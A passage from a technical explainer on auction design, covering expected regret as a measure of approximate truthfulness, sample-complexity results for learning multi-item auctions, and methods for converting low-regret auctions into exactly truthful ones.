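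The usual way around this is to search only among auctions that are truthful by construction. For one additive buyer and several items, a 1987 theorem by Rochet describes all such auctions. The buyer's utility, as a function of their values, must be convex, never fall as a value rises, and rise by at most 1 for each unit increase in an item's value. Any function that meets these conditions corresponds to a truthful auction. Its slope with respect to an item's value is the probability that the buyer gets that item. A designer can therefore search over these functions, and every auction considered will be truthful.

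There is no comparably usable description for several bidders, because their menus must never lead two of them to choose the same item.

Expected regret gets around both problems. A designer can compute the regret of any allocation and payment rules, without first knowing what the truthful ones look like. Because expected regret is an average, the designer can estimate it from samples, much as one estimates revenue. (How many samples this takes is a separate problem.) It also gives the designer something to improve. Truthfulness is a yes-or-no property, so it can't tell us which of two untruthful auctions is closer to being truthful. But if an auction's rules depend smoothly on some parameters, the designer can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect revenue and regret, and adjust the parameters to increase

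expected revenue − λ · (sum of the bidders' expected regrets),

where a larger λ puts more weight on keeping regret low.

### When zero regret means truthful

Regret is never negative, because telling the truth is one of the bidder's options. Its average can therefore be zero only if regret is zero with probability 1. This condition is nearly the same as DSIC, but differs from it in two ways.

One condition is that the distribution must have full support, meaning that every region of possible valuation profiles has positive probability. If bidders' values in the distribution are always below 0.5, zero expected regret doesn't show whether a bidder with a value of 0.8 could gain by misreporting it.

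Expected regret can also be zero for an auction that isn't DSIC if buyers gain from misreporting only at isolated values. Suppose a seller posts a price of 1/2 but charges 0.7 to a buyer who reports exactly 0.7. A buyer with that value would save 0.2 by reporting 0.6. But a value drawn uniformly from [0,1] is exactly 0.7 with probability zero, so expected regret is zero. This can't happen if the allocation and payments change continuously with the reports, because regret then changes continuously too. If regret is positive at one profile, it is also positive in a small region around it, and that region has positive probability.

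In practice, training gets regret close to zero but not all the way. So what matters more is what a small positive number means.

### Revenue that comes only from regret

Consider one buyer with a value uniform on [0,1]. The best truthful auction posts a price of 1/2 and earns 1/4. Now suppose the buyer wins if their report b is at least 1/2, and then pays

1/2 + a(b − 1/2),

where a is between 0 and 1. When a = 0 this is the posted price, and when a = 1 a winning buyer pays their whole report.

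A buyer with a value v above 1/2 gets the item either way, so their best lie is to report 1/2 and pay 1/2. Their regret is a(v − 1/2). A buyer with a value below 1/2 has no regret, because no winning report costs less than 1/2. Averaging over all values gives

- expected regret = a/8,
- expected revenue from truthful reports = 1/4 + a/8.

All of the revenue above 1/4 comes from regret. With a = 0.08, expected regret is 0.01 and the auction seems to earn 0.26, which is 4% more than the best truthful auction. But once the buyer learns to report 1/2, the seller earns 1/4 again. Small regret also doesn't imply small lies, because for any positive a, a buyer with a value of 1 does best by reporting 1/2.

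In this auction, each unit of regret adds one unit of revenue, but in other auctions it can add much more. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balseiro, Besbes and Castro, 2021) studies one buyer and one item, and requires regret to be at most η for every value, which is stricter than limiting the average. If the auction can't randomize, the seller can gain at most on the order of η. If it can, and the revenue curve is smooth around the best price, as it is for uniform values, the seller can gain on the order of η^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a regret limit of 0.001 then allows about 0.01 of extra revenue, and a limit of 0.000001 allows about 0.0001.

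The extra revenue comes from selling lotteries. Under a posted price, a high-value buyer can get the lowest price with a single lie, so the seller can overcharge them by at most η. Suppose instead that the chance of winning rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a range of reports around the best price. A buyer who understates their value by a lot now gives up much of their chance of winning, and one who understates it slightly saves only a little. The seller can add a surcharge of about η at each of several steps along the range, and a high-value buyer pays all of them. Randomizing costs the seller little, because the revenue curve is almost flat near the best price. (If the curve is even flatter than usual, the possible gain approaches order √η, and if it has a sharp peak the gain falls back towards order η.)

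When a low-regret auction appears to earn more than the best truthful one, its small regret doesn't show that the seller would actually collect the extra revenue. Balseiro and colleagues assume the seller would, because in their model the buyer accepts any report that gives a utility within η of the best possible, and picks whichever of these the seller prefers.

If the buyer doesn't cooperate in this way, the seller can lose far more than the buyer gains. Suppose a buyer's value is always 1. If they report 1, they get the item at a price of 1, and if they report 0, they get a 1% chance of receiving it for free. The buyer's regret is 0.01, but if they report 0 to get that gain, the seller's revenue falls from 1 to 0. The seller could prevent this by cutting the price by a little more than 0.01. Discounts like this are one way to turn a low-regret auction into an exactly truthful one.

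### Averages, quantiles and worst cases

An expected regret of 0.001 could mean that every bidder can always gain 0.001 by lying. It could also mean that one profile in 500 lets a bidder gain 0.5 and the rest offer nothing. Markov's inequality limits how common large gains can be. For any threshold t,

probability that regret is at least t ≤ r/t.

Dütting and colleagues show that when expected regret is 0.001, regret exceeds 0.01 at most 10% of the time. The bound doesn't limit how much bidders can gain from lying in those rare cases. Bidders know their own valuations, so if the large gains all go to bidders with one unusual valuation, those bidders have a strong reason to lie every time, however low the average regret is.

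Three other measures are stricter about this. An auction is η-DSIC if no bidder can gain more than η by lying at any profile. It is η-BIC if interim regret is at most η for every valuation a bidder might have. A quantile measure is the level that regret stays below in, say, 90% of profiles. The table gives all four measures for the one-buyer auction with a = 0.08 and for the two-bidder auction in which the winner pays half their report.

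| Measure | One buyer, a = 0.08 | Winner pays half their report |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest η for η-DSIC | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Smallest η for η-BIC | 0.04 | 0 |
| Expected regret | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| 90% quantile of regret | 0.032 | 0.317 |

An η-DSIC auction is also η-BIC, and its expected regret is at most η. Neither η-BIC nor an expected regret of at most η implies the other. The second auction is exactly BIC but has high expected regret, and in the first auction a buyer with a value of 1 can gain four times the average gain by misreporting.

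Lubin and Parkes suggest using quantiles of ex post regret as a compromise. Ex post regret assumes that bidders know more than they do, and ignoring the few percent of cases with the highest regret is a crude correction for this. They cite experiments by Lubin in which payment rules with low regret at the 70th or 80th percentile led to equilibrium bids close to bidders' true valuations, but add that no theory yet explained the connection.

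### Where the idea came from

Economists studied approximate truthfulness long before anyone trained auctions on samples. In 1976, Roberts and Postlewaite examined how much a trader in a large market can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. A single trader there usually has little influence on prices, so the gain tends to shrink as the market grows.

Computer scientists had a different motive, to save computing time. VCG payments can be very slow to calculate exactly. *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions* (Kothari, Parkes and Suri, 2002) presents a fast and approximately truthful approximation for selling many units of one good. The same trade-off appears in *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026), where advertisers' relative regret is mostly below 10% under VCG-style prices, which are quick to compute. This is about ten times as high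 as under slower payments based on Myerson's work.

Most of this early work tried to limit the largest possible gain. In 2012, Dütting, Fischer and their co-authors made expected regret the target by treating payment design as a classification problem. They applied a fixed rule for who gets what to sampled valuation profiles, then trained a classifier to predict what a given bidder would receive. The classifier had to score each outcome as the bidder's value for it minus a price that depends only on the other bidders' reports, and predict the outcome with the highest score.

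If such a classifier is always right, the rule gives the bidder their favourite outcome at those prices, so charging those prices makes the auction truthful. For example, when one item goes to the highest bidder, the price of winning has to be the highest rival bid, which gives the second-price auction. When the classifier is wrong, the bidder would have preferred another outcome, and the difference in score is their regret. Training the classifier to keep these differences small keeps expected regret small.

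Revenue was a secondary concern in that work. RegretNet, which first appeared in 2017, dropped the fixed allocation rule and made revenue the objective. It also allowed a bidder's payment to depend directly on their own report. In the 2012 design, a lie could help a bidder only by changing what they received, but in RegretNet it may also let them pay less for the same items, as in the one-buyer example.

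### Will bidders bother to lie?

The main defence of low-regret auctions is that small gains from lying aren't worth the trouble of finding. Schummer's *Almost-Dominant Strategy Implementation* (2004) bases a solution concept on the premise that players with little to gain from manipulation will not attempt it. Lubin and Parkes describe this as a cost C of manipulating, which could come from learning about the other bidders, working out the best lie, or feeling dishonest. If regret is below C, a bidder has no reason to lie.

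This is plausible for a person bidding in a single auction, but less so for software that bids in millions of them. Suppose values are in dollars and the average gain from lying is $0.001. A program that bids a million times a day would make $1,000 a day from lying, and it might have to find the lie only once. In the one-buyer auction, the program needs no information about rivals, because reporting 1/2 is the best lie for every value above 1/2. Balcan and colleagues note that Lahaie and co-authors built tools in 2018 that let buyers in ad auctions estimate how truthful an auction is.

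Evidence from voting casts doubt on the idea that profitable lies are hard to find. Lubin and Parkes report that many voting rules are easy to manipulate, and that even random misreports succeed fairly often when voters' preferences are random.

Expected regret can overstate the incentive to lie as well as understate it. Software usually can't see its rivals' bids before choosing its own, so it may not be able to capture all of its ex post regret. In the auction where the winner pays half their report, a program facing a truthful rival could experiment indefinitely and find nothing better than reporting truthfully, even though its expected regret is 1/8. Interim regret is the better guide for this kind of bidder.

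Expected regret is also calculated on the assumption that the other bidders are truthful. If some of them start to lie, the rest may face reports that were rare or absent in the samples, and their regret could be much higher. An expected regret of r doesn't show where bidding would then settle. In 2012, Dütting and colleagues wrote that they knew of no direct implication of ex post regret for equilibrium behaviour, except that an auction with zero regret on every input is truthful. They based their case for using regret on the cost of manipulation.

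### Designing for bidders who don't tell the truth

A seller could also give up on truthful reports and design the auction around the bids that people will actually make. Many real auctions work without truthful bids. For decades after 1929, the US Treasury sold bills in auctions where winners paid their own bids, and several large display-ad exchanges switched to first-price auctions around 2018.

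In principle, a seller can reverse the revelation principle to turn any BIC auction into one where winners pay their bids. But the result is usually complicated and requires detailed knowledge of the bidders' value distributions. A first-price auction is simple, and it works well if all bidders have the same distribution, because the bidder with the highest value then wins in equilibrium. If the distributions differ, a bidder with a lower value can win, and in some cases the total value is about 13% below the highest possible.

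*Non-revelation Mechanism Design* (Hartline and Taggart, 2016) gets around this by making bidders compete only with others from the same population. The market runs many times, as one for online ads does. In each round, one bidder arrives from each of n populations, each with its own distribution of values. The seller groups T rounds together, ranks each bidder against the other T − 1 from the same population, and uses the size of the bids only when charging the winners.

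Each rank stands for an average value. If T = 4 and a population's values are uniform on [0,1], the four bidders' values average 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, from highest to lowest. A seller who wants revenue uses the corresponding virtual values, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. In each round, the seller serves the feasible group with the highest total, and the winners pay their bids.

Bidders in this auction bid below their values. But bidders from the same population all face the same situation, and in the only equilibrium, those with higher values bid more, so the ranking is the same as if everyone had been truthful. With n populations and T rounds, the loss is at most on the order of (n/T)^(1/3) of the optimal revenue. Ignoring constants, it takes about 10,000 rounds to get the loss down to 10% with ten populations. The seller can also use bids from past rounds to re-optimize the auction, without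 needing a sample of true values.

Hartline and Taggart apply the same analysis to learning from truthful samples. For regular distributions and any constraint on who can be served together, they prove that a computationally efficient method can come within a fraction ε of the optimal revenue using on the order of n^5/ε^8 sampled profiles. For n = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10^13 profiles, so the bound matters mainly because it is polynomial.

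Their approach assumes that bidders have found the equilibrium, instead of assuming that they ignore small gains. It also applies only when each bidder has a single value for being served. Bidders may want different bundles, but each must want only one known bundle. A bidder with separate values for several items can't be ranked on a single scale, so the method doesn't solve the problem that led designers to measure regret.

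## Does allowing slightly untruthful auctions make the multi-item optimum learnable?

With several bidders and several items, a seller who accepts a slightly untruthful auction can get as close as they like to the optimal revenue with a polynomial number of samples, if all values are independent. Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018) proved this in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* without knowing what the optimal auction looks like. Earlier results for this setting guaranteed only a constant fraction of the optimum.

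Their theorem covers n bidders and m items. Each bidder's value for each item has its own distribution on [0,H], and the seller has N samples from each of these nm distributions. For any ε and δ, and any small enough η, an N that is polynomial in n, m, H, 1/ε, 1/η and ln(1/δ) is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an auction that

- is individually rational,
- is η-BIC, and
- earns within ε of the best η-BIC auction.

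Revenue here means what the auction collects if bidders report truthfully, even though a lie may gain them up to η.

The theorem only requires that a small change in a bidder's value for one item never has a disproportionate effect on their value for an outcome. Bidders can therefore be additive or unit-demand, or even find one item worthless without another. The formulas below are for additive bidders.

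### The method

The seller chooses a grid width g and then does the following:

1. Round every sampled value down to a multiple of g. For each bidder and item, treat the rounded samples as the whole distribution.
2. Find the BIC auction that earns the most from bidders whose values come independently from these nm distributions.
3. In the real sale, round all bids down to multiples of g, run the auction from step 2 on them, and charge each bidder m·g less. The discount ensures that rounding never makes a truthful bidder regret taking part.

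Step 2 puts no limit on the form of the auction, but the seller avoids overfitting by mixing values from different samples. Suppose there are two samples, and a bidder's values for two items are (0.8, 0.3) in one and (0.2, 0.9) in the other. The auction in step 2 also has to work for bidders with values (0.8, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.3), and all four combinations are equally likely. The lottery auction of Dughmi and colleagues failed because it offered each sampled buyer a lottery over that buyer's favourite items. Such a lottery would earn little even in step 2, because most buyers there have combinations of favourites that never occurred in the data.

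### Counting the auctions the method could choose

After rounding, all that matters about the samples for one bidder and one item is how often each grid value occurred. Each frequency is one of the N + 1 fractions 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, and there are about H/g grid values. The nm distributions together can therefore take at most

(N + 1)^(nmH/g)

forms. Step 2 produces one auction for each form, so this is also a limit on the number of auctions the seller could end up with.

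Uniform convergence over K auctions takes a number of samples proportional to ln K. Here ln K is at most (nmH/g) · ln(N + 1), where N is the number of samples the seller has. K can grow as the seller collects more data, but ln K grows no faster than ln N, so N eventually exceeds the number of samples needed. If K were exponential in N, ln K would grow as fast as N, and more data might never help.

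The union bound requires a concentration inequality for a single auction. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly because the mixed valuation profiles are not independent draws, so Gonczarowski and Weinberg use an inequality of Babichenko, Barman and Peretz. If an auction's revenue is always between 0 and R, the chance that its expected revenue under the sampled distributions differs from its true expected revenue by more than t is at most (4R/t) · exp(−t²N/(8R²)). Reaching a given confidence with this inequality takes roughly 16 times as many samples as with Hoeffding's.

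### Comparing with an optimum nobody knows

Uniform convergence shows that the chosen auction earns about as much from new bidders as it did on the samples. The seller also needs to know that its revenue on the samples is not far below what the optimal auction earns from new bidders.

The proof can add a version of the optimal auction to the list because the optimal auction, though unknown, doesn't depend on the samples. This version accepts only grid values. If a bidder reports 0.6 on a grid of width 0.1, the auction draws a new value between 0.6 and 0.7 from the bidder's true distribution and runs the optimal auction on that value. The seller can't run this version without knowing the true distribution, but the proof only requires that it exist. Adding one auction hardly changes the length of the list.

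Suppose every auction on the longer list has a sample revenue within t of its true revenue, and the grid version of the optimum is one of the options in step 2. Then, by the usual uniform convergence argument, the chosen auction earns within 2t of the optimum, apart from small rounding losses. But step 2 considers only auctions that are BIC for the sampled distributions, and the grid version may not be.

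### Where the slack comes in

Whether an auction is BIC depends on the distribution of the other bidders' values, so an auction that is BIC for the sampled distributions may reward lying under the true ones.

Gonczarowski and Weinberg deal with this by using the samples to estimate incentives as well as revenue. For each auction on the list, they require the bidder's average utility to be nearly the same under the sampled and true distributions for every combination of bidder, valuation on the grid and possible report. This adds n · (H/g)^(2m) conditions per auction, or 20,000 for two bidders, two items and ten grid values. Because this number does not depend on N, it has little effect on the sample size.

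Slack enters the final auction in two places:

- **Sampling error.** The samples may overstate what a bidder gets from telling the truth by up to m·g, and understate what they get from a lie by the same amount. A lie that seemed useless could therefore gain 2m·g.
- **Rounding.** A bidder with a value of 0.67 takes part in an auction designed for a value of 0.6. This can add another 2m·g.

The auction is therefore η-BIC with η = 4m·g. A finer grid and more samples make η smaller but never zero.

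The same errors make the grid version of the optimum only almost BIC for the sampled distributions, so it may earn more on them than the exactly BIC auction chosen in step 2. A general bound on how much revenue a small violation of BIC can add limits this loss to 4nm·√(2Hg), which brings the total loss to at most 4nm · (g + √(2Hg)).

### How many samples this takes

Suppose there are two bidders and two items, values are in [0,1], and the grid width is 0.1. The seller wants the sample averages to be within 0.1 of the true ones with 95% confidence. There are 40 frequencies, and revenue is at most 2, so the union bound requires

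N ≥ (8 · 2² / 0.1²) · (40 · ln(N + 1) + 17).

The smallest such N is about 1.9 million samples from each distribution. At that point there are up to 10^251 possible auctions.

This makes revenue on the samples a reliable guide only to within 0.1, and it doesn't guarantee that the seller loses at most 0.1. With g = 0.1, η is 0.8 and the limit on the total loss is 8.8, although the two items together are never worth more than 2. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires g to be about 0.00002, which raises N to about 1.7 × 10^17. Gonczarowski and Weinberg say they preferred general results to tight polynomials, and nobody knows how much smaller the true requirement is. They report that a later lower bound rules out large savings unless someone finds a better way to round values and remove slack, or discovers useful structure in optimal multi-item auctions.

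If a bidder's values for different items are correlated rather than independent, the seller can't mix values from different samples and has to estimate how often each combination of values occurs. There are (H/g)^m combinations per bidder, compared with m·H/g separate values. The table applies the same formula to two bidders, with the same grid and accuracy as before.

| Items | Dependence between a bidder's values | Frequencies | Samples |
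|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Independent | 40 | 1.9 million |
| 2 | Correlated | 200 | 10 million |
| 10 | Independent | 200 | 320 million |
| 10 | Correlated only within five pairs | 1,000 | 1.7 billion |
| 10 | Correlated | 20 billion | 6 × 10^16 |

If values are correlated only within pairs of items, the number of grid values for each pair is squared, so the number of samples needed is still polynomial in m. If correlation is unrestricted, the number of samples is exponential in m, and the lower bound of Dughmi and colleagues implies that this is unavoidable.

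### One item or one buyer

With one item, the same method gives an exactly truthful auction, because Step 2 produces Myerson's auction for the sampled distributions, which is DSIC whatever the true distributions are. Rounding keeps the auction truthful. For example, if a bidder with a value of 0.67 wins with any bid of 0.6 or more, they pay 0.6, and no other bid would get them the item for less. Step 2 is also fast with one item. Devanur, Huang and Psomas had already used this method for one item, but the new proof works for any constraint on which bidders the seller can serve together.

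With one buyer and several items, BIC and DSIC are the same because there are no other bidders whose values the seller could misjudge. The seller can remove the buyer's remaining incentive to misreport by discounting prices, an idea that Gonczarowski and Weinberg credit to Noam Nisan. If the buyer could gain at most η by switching to another option on the auction's menu, the seller reduces every price on the menu by a fraction √η. For example, if η is 0.0001, all prices fall by 1%. An option that was more than 0.01 cheaper then gets a discount that is smaller by more than 0.0001, so switching to it no longer benefits the buyer. The buyer may still switch to a slightly cheaper option, but the seller loses at most about 0.01 from that, plus 1% of the revenue.

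With several bidders, a discount isn't enough to make a slightly untruthful auction fully truthful, because the bidders' choices could conflict. A general method can do this, but running it could take exponentially many further samples.

### Computation and the stronger kind of truthfulness

The theorem covers only how much data the seller needs, and it assumes unlimited computing power. Step 2 requires finding the best auction for known distributions, and no efficient general method is known. A grid width of 0.00002 gives about 50,000 possible values for each item, whereas Dütting and colleagues needed 69 hours to solve a problem with five values per item.

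If an efficient method existed for known distributions, then by the theorem it would also work from samples. The same holds for methods that guarantee only a share of the optimal revenue. For example, if a method efficiently finds an auction that earns a third of the optimum when the distributions are known, the seller can use it in step 2 and earn nearly a third of the optimum from samples.

For η-DSIC auctions, the result is weaker. The seller can learn an η-DSIC auction that earns within ε of the best exactly DSIC auction, but the proof doesn't compare it with the best η-DSIC auction. That comparison would require a bound on how much more an η-DSIC auction can earn than a DSIC one, which Gonczarowski and Weinberg leave open. The best DSIC auction can also be a lower benchmark than the best BIC auction, which sometimes earns more when there are several items.

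Measuring loss against an easier benchmark takes far fewer samples, because the loss is then at most 4nm·g, with no square root. In the example with two bidders and two items, a grid width of 0.00625 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. That takes about 2.9 billion samples from each distribution, and no bidder can gain more than 0.05 by lying.

### Designing for a distribution that is slightly wrong

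The counting proof handles statistics and auction design together, but Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis (2019) separate them in *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence*. The seller first estimates the distribution by any method, then designs an auction that works for every distribution close to the estimate. The estimate can come from samples, market research or data with recording errors. Cai and Daskalakis had earlier done this for simple auctions and independent item values, guaranteeing a constant fraction of the optimal revenue.

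The result depends on how we measure the distance between the estimated and true distributions. One measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If each of n bidders' estimated distributions is within ε of the true one, we can pair estimated bidders with real ones so that all their valuations match with probability at least 1 − nε. An auction designed for the estimated bidders then earns nearly the same revenue from the real ones and gives them nearly the same incentives.

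But total variation distance is too strict for most data. If a buyer's value is always 0.70 and the estimate is always 0.69, the distance is 1, the largest possible. The empirical distribution of samples from a continuous distribution is also at distance 1 from the true one, however many samples there are, because a new value almost never equals a sampled one.

Brustle and colleagues therefore use the Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are within ε of each other if we can pair their draws so that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the paired valuations differ by at most ε in total across all items. The distance between a valuation that is always 0.70 and one that is always 0.69 is then 0.01.

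To connect the two measures, Brustle and colleagues round both distributions to a grid shifted by a random amount. Without the shift, the grid might have a boundary at 0.70, which would always separate 0.69 from 0.70. With a random shift and cells 0.1 wide, a boundary falls between them only 10% of the time, and otherwise both values round to the same point. In general, with cells of width √ε, the rounded distributions have a total variation distance of order √ε on average.

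The seller's auction picks a random shift, rounds the bids, and runs the optimal auction for the rounded estimate, with small adjustments to keep it individually rational. The seller doesn't need to know in which direction the estimate is wrong. One auction works for every true distribution within ε of the estimate. For additive bidders it is η-BIC, where η is of order

nmHε + m·√(nHε),

and it earns within order n·η + n·√(mHη) of the best η-BIC auction. With two bidders, two items and H = 1, an error of 0.0001 in the estimates gives an η of about 0.03, ignoring constants.

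The slack is unavoidable here because BIC depends on the other bidders' true distributions, which the seller doesn't know. Restricting the search to DSIC auctions would remove this dependence, but for some distributions it would lose a constant fraction of the optimal revenue. As before, the slack disappears with one item or one buyer.

When item values are independent, about m³H/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate one bidder's distribution to within ε. Combining this bound with the robust auction gives a second proof of Gonczarowski and Weinberg's theorem.

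### Correlated values with a simple structure

The separation is most useful when a bidder's item values are correlated, because the seller can use whatever statistical methods suit the correlation. Values must still be independent across bidders.

Brustle and colleagues give the example of a buyer's values for an umbrella, sunglasses, skis and a surfboard. All four depend on where the buyer lives, so they are correlated, but among buyers from the same US state they are independent. This is a simple Bayesian network, a model in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, called its parents.

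Such a model is much easier to estimate than an arbitrary distribution. Suppose there are ten items, each value has ten possible levels, and the network has 50 states. An arbitrary distribution has nearly ten billion separate probabilities. The network has 4,549, with 49 for the states and 9 for each item in each state.

The number of samples needed depends on d, the largest number of parents any variable has, which is 1 in this example. If values have k possible levels, a number of samples polynomial in n, m, H, k^(d+1), 1/ε, 1/η and ln(1/δ) is enough to learn an η-BIC auction within ε of the best. A similar bound holds for Markov random fields, which describe a distribution as a product of factors that each involve only a small group of variables. There, d is the size of the largest group, and the bound is polynomial in m^d and k^d. For continuous values, the distributions must also be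 smooth enough, and the bounds are larger.

The seller doesn't need to know which variables depend on which, or even observe them all. In the example, the data could leave out the buyer's state. The proof estimates the distribution by listing enough candidate models that, whatever the truth is, at least one is close to it, then using the samples to compare them in a kind of tournament. The sample size depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, just as it does for the number of auctions.

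Any distribution fits one of these models if d is large enough, so the models don't avoid the exponential lower bound. The hard example of Dughmi and colleagues needs a d of order m. The theorems don't address the practical question of whether real buyers' values have a structure with a small d.

### One buyer and any correlation

With one buyer, a simpler way to protect an auction against errors in the distribution is to lower prices slightly. If a seller charges $1 and the buyer's value is $0.99 instead of $1.01, revenue falls from $1 to nothing. At $0.98, the buyer would still have bought, and the seller would have lost only two cents. *The Root of Revenue Continuity* (Hart and Nisan, 2024) shows that a uniform discount works just as well for a complicated menu over many items.

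They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance W(X,Y). We pair draws from X with draws from Y so as to make the average difference between the two valuations as small as possible, again adding up the differences over items. That smallest average is the distance. If Rev(X) is the optimal revenue under X, then for an additive buyer

|√Rev(X) − √Rev(Y)| ≤ √W(X,Y).

Item values may be correlated in any way and need not be bounded. If the optimal revenue under X is 1 and the distance between X and Y is 0.0001, the optimal revenue under Y is between 0.980 and 1.021. A distance that small can change revenue by 1%. For example, the seller earns 1 if a buyer's value is always 1, but can earn only 0.99 if the value is 0.99 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise. The distance between these two distributions is 0.0001.

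The proof uses only the definition of truthfulness. Let x(v) be the probabilities of getting each item for a buyer with valuation v, and let p(v) be the payment. Take another valuation z and scale it up by a factor λ > 1. A buyer with valuation v must not want to report λz, and a buyer with valuation λz must not want to report v:

x(v)·v − p(v) ≥ x(λz)·v − p(λz)
x(λz)·λz − p(λz) ≥ x(v)·λz − p(v).

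Dividing the second line by λ and adding it to the first gives

(1 − 1/λ) · (p(v) − p(λz)) ≤ (x(v) − x(λz))·(v − z) ≤ |v − z|,

where |v − z| is the total difference over all items. The last step holds because no probability can change by more than 1. So if v and z are close, a buyer with valuation v pays at most slightly more than one with valuation λz. Scaling all values up by λ also scales the optimal revenue up by λ, so averaging over pairs gives

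Rev(X) ≤ λ·Rev(Y) + (λ/(λ − 1)) · W(X,Y).

The best choice of λ turns the right-hand side into (√Rev(Y) + √W(X,Y))², and swapping X and Y gives the other direction.

If every price is divided by λ, a buyer with valuation z makes the same choices as a buyer with valuation λz would at the original prices. The seller can therefore find the optimal auction for the sampled buyers by solving a linear program, then reduce every price by the same small percentage. If the optimal revenue on the sample is at most 1 and the sample is within 0.000625 of the true distribution, a 2.5% discount guarantees a revenue loss of at most 0.1, even if the auction severely overfits the sample.

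This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound for correlated values, because a sample may have to be exponentially large to get that close to the true distribution. In the lottery example of Dughmi and colleagues, a new buyer values a ticket at so much less than its price that a discount of a few percent doesn't change the buyer's decision.

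## Can a low-regret auction be made exactly truthful, and at what cost in revenue?

The revenue figure for a low-regret auction is calculated by assuming that bidders tell the truth even when they would gain by lying. A seller who doesn't want to rely on this assumption can try to convert the auction into an exactly truthful one, but this usually reduces revenue. With one buyer, a small discount is enough. With several bidders and many items, a conversion exists, but nobody knows how to run it with a reasonable number of samples.

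### One buyer

To make a low-regret auction exactly truthful, the seller lists every allocation and price that some report would have produced, cuts all the prices by a fraction θ, and lets the buyer choose from the list. This is truthful because the buyer always gets their favourite option. Gonczarowski and Weinberg use the discount when regret is at most η for every valuation. The discount also works when only the expected regret r is small.

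Suppose a buyer with valuation v used to get the allocation x(v) at the price p(v), and after the discount picks the option meant for a buyer with valuation w. Their regret in the original auction limits how much better that option could have been:

v·x(w) − p(w) ≤ v·x(v) − p(v) + regret(v).

At the discounted prices, it is at least as good as their old option:

v·x(v) − (1 − θ)·p(v) ≤ v·x(w) − (1 − θ)·p(w).

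Adding the two lines cancels the values and leaves p(w) ≥ p(v) − regret(v)/θ. The buyer now pays (1 − θ)·p(w). If R is the original revenue, averaging over valuations gives

new revenue ≥ (1 − θ) · (R − r/θ).

The best choice is θ = √(r/R), which makes the right-hand side equal to (√R − √r)². In *Simple Mechanisms for a Subadditive Buyer and Applications to Revenue Monotonicity*, Rubinstein and Weinberg use the same two inequalities to bound how much revenue a seller can lose when a buyer's values rise slightly.

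In the earlier example of two items with values uniform on [0,1], a low-regret auction might appear to earn 0.553 with an expected regret of 0.00023. The best discount is then about 2%, which guarantees revenue of about 0.531. That is 4% less than 0.553, and less than the 0.544 earned by selling the pair at a single price. The converted auction may earn much more than its guarantee, and the seller can check this on fresh samples because the buyer now has no reason to lie.

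The bound also gives a minimum regret for any auction that earns more than a truthful one can. In this example, no truthful auction earns more than 0.549, so an auction that appears to earn 0.553 must have an expected regret of at least 0.000006.

### Why the loss grows with the square root of regret

A buyer who gains almost nothing by switching may still move to a much cheaper option. With a discount of θ, however, a buyer whose regret is 0.0002 won't switch to an option more than 0.0002/θ cheaper.

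A larger discount θ prevents more of these switches but loses more revenue through lower prices. In the example, a 2% discount costs the seller about 0.011 in lower prices and at most another 0.011 in switches. Halving the discount would halve the first loss and double the second. The two losses balance when θ is proportional to √r. The total loss is then also proportional to √r, so the seller has to cut regret by a factor of 100 to cut the loss by a factor of 10.

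In general, no conversion can improve much on this rate. In the most extreme cases, the lottery auctions of Balseiro and colleagues appear to earn close to order √η more than any truthful auction, and any conversion to a truthful auction loses that extra revenue.

### Why the discount fails with several bidders

With several bidders, two of them may choose the same item after the discount, even in a second-price auction, which is already truthful. Suppose the bidders' values are 0.80 and 0.78. The first can buy the item for 0.78, while the second would have to pay 0.80 and so doesn't want it. After a 10% discount, the prices are 0.702 and 0.72, and both bidders want the item.

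The seller could instead let each bidder choose which valuation to report, and run the original auction on those reports. This never sells an item twice, but it changes the distribution of reports that the other bidders face. A report that was best against truthful rivals may not be best against rivals who also report strategically.

### Replicas and surrogates

The standard conversion from η-BIC to BIC lets bidders choose a report without changing the distribution of reports. Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian devised the underlying method in 2011 for auctions that maximize welfare, the total value that bidders receive. Daskalakis and Weinberg adapted it to revenue in 2012, and Rubinstein and Weinberg later used a version of it. For each bidder, the seller does the following:

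1. Discount all prices in the original auction by a fraction θ.
2. Draw a large number of valuations, called surrogates, from the bidder's distribution. Draw another set, called replicas, from the same distribution, one fewer than the surrogates. Add the real bidder to the replicas, so that the two groups are the same size.
3. For each replica and surrogate, calculate the average utility that the replica would get from the discounted auction by reporting the surrogate's valuation.
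4. Match replicas to surrogates so that total utility is as high as possible, and charge VCG prices for the surrogates. Pair any replicas left over with the remaining surrogates at random.
5. Run the discounted auction once, with each real bidder's surrogate reporting in their place. A bidder matched in step 4 gets the surrogate's items and pays the surrogate's price plus the VCG price. A bidder paired at random gets nothing and pays nothing.

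The real bidder's valuation comes from the same distribution as the replicas, so the bidder is equally likely to end up with any of the surrogates. Rivals therefore face a surrogate whose valuation is a random draw from the bidder's true distribution, just as if the bidder had been truthful in the original auction, so the utilities in step 3 are correct. Each bidder is in effect taking part in a VCG auction for surrogates, which makes truth-telling best. No item sells twice, because the original auction runs only once.

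With enough draws, almost every replica can be matched to a surrogate with nearly the same valuation, and this matching would give the seller almost all of the discounted revenue. The actual matching might leave out some surrogates and lose their payments, but the discount makes this rare, so revenue holds up. With a 2% discount, leaving out a surrogate that pays 0.5 forfeits a rebate of 0.01. When η is 0.0001, each replica gains at most about 0.0001 by switching surrogates, so about 100 of them would have to switch to make up for the lost rebate.

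If the original auction is η-BIC and earns R, the new auction earns at least

(1 − θ) · (R − nη/θ).

This is the one-buyer formula with nη in place of r. Rubinstein and Weinberg state it for η-BIC auctions, but the proof adds up, over randomly drawn replicas, the gains from switching, so it should also work with the sum of the bidders' expected regrets in place of nη.

### The gap between almost truthful and truthful

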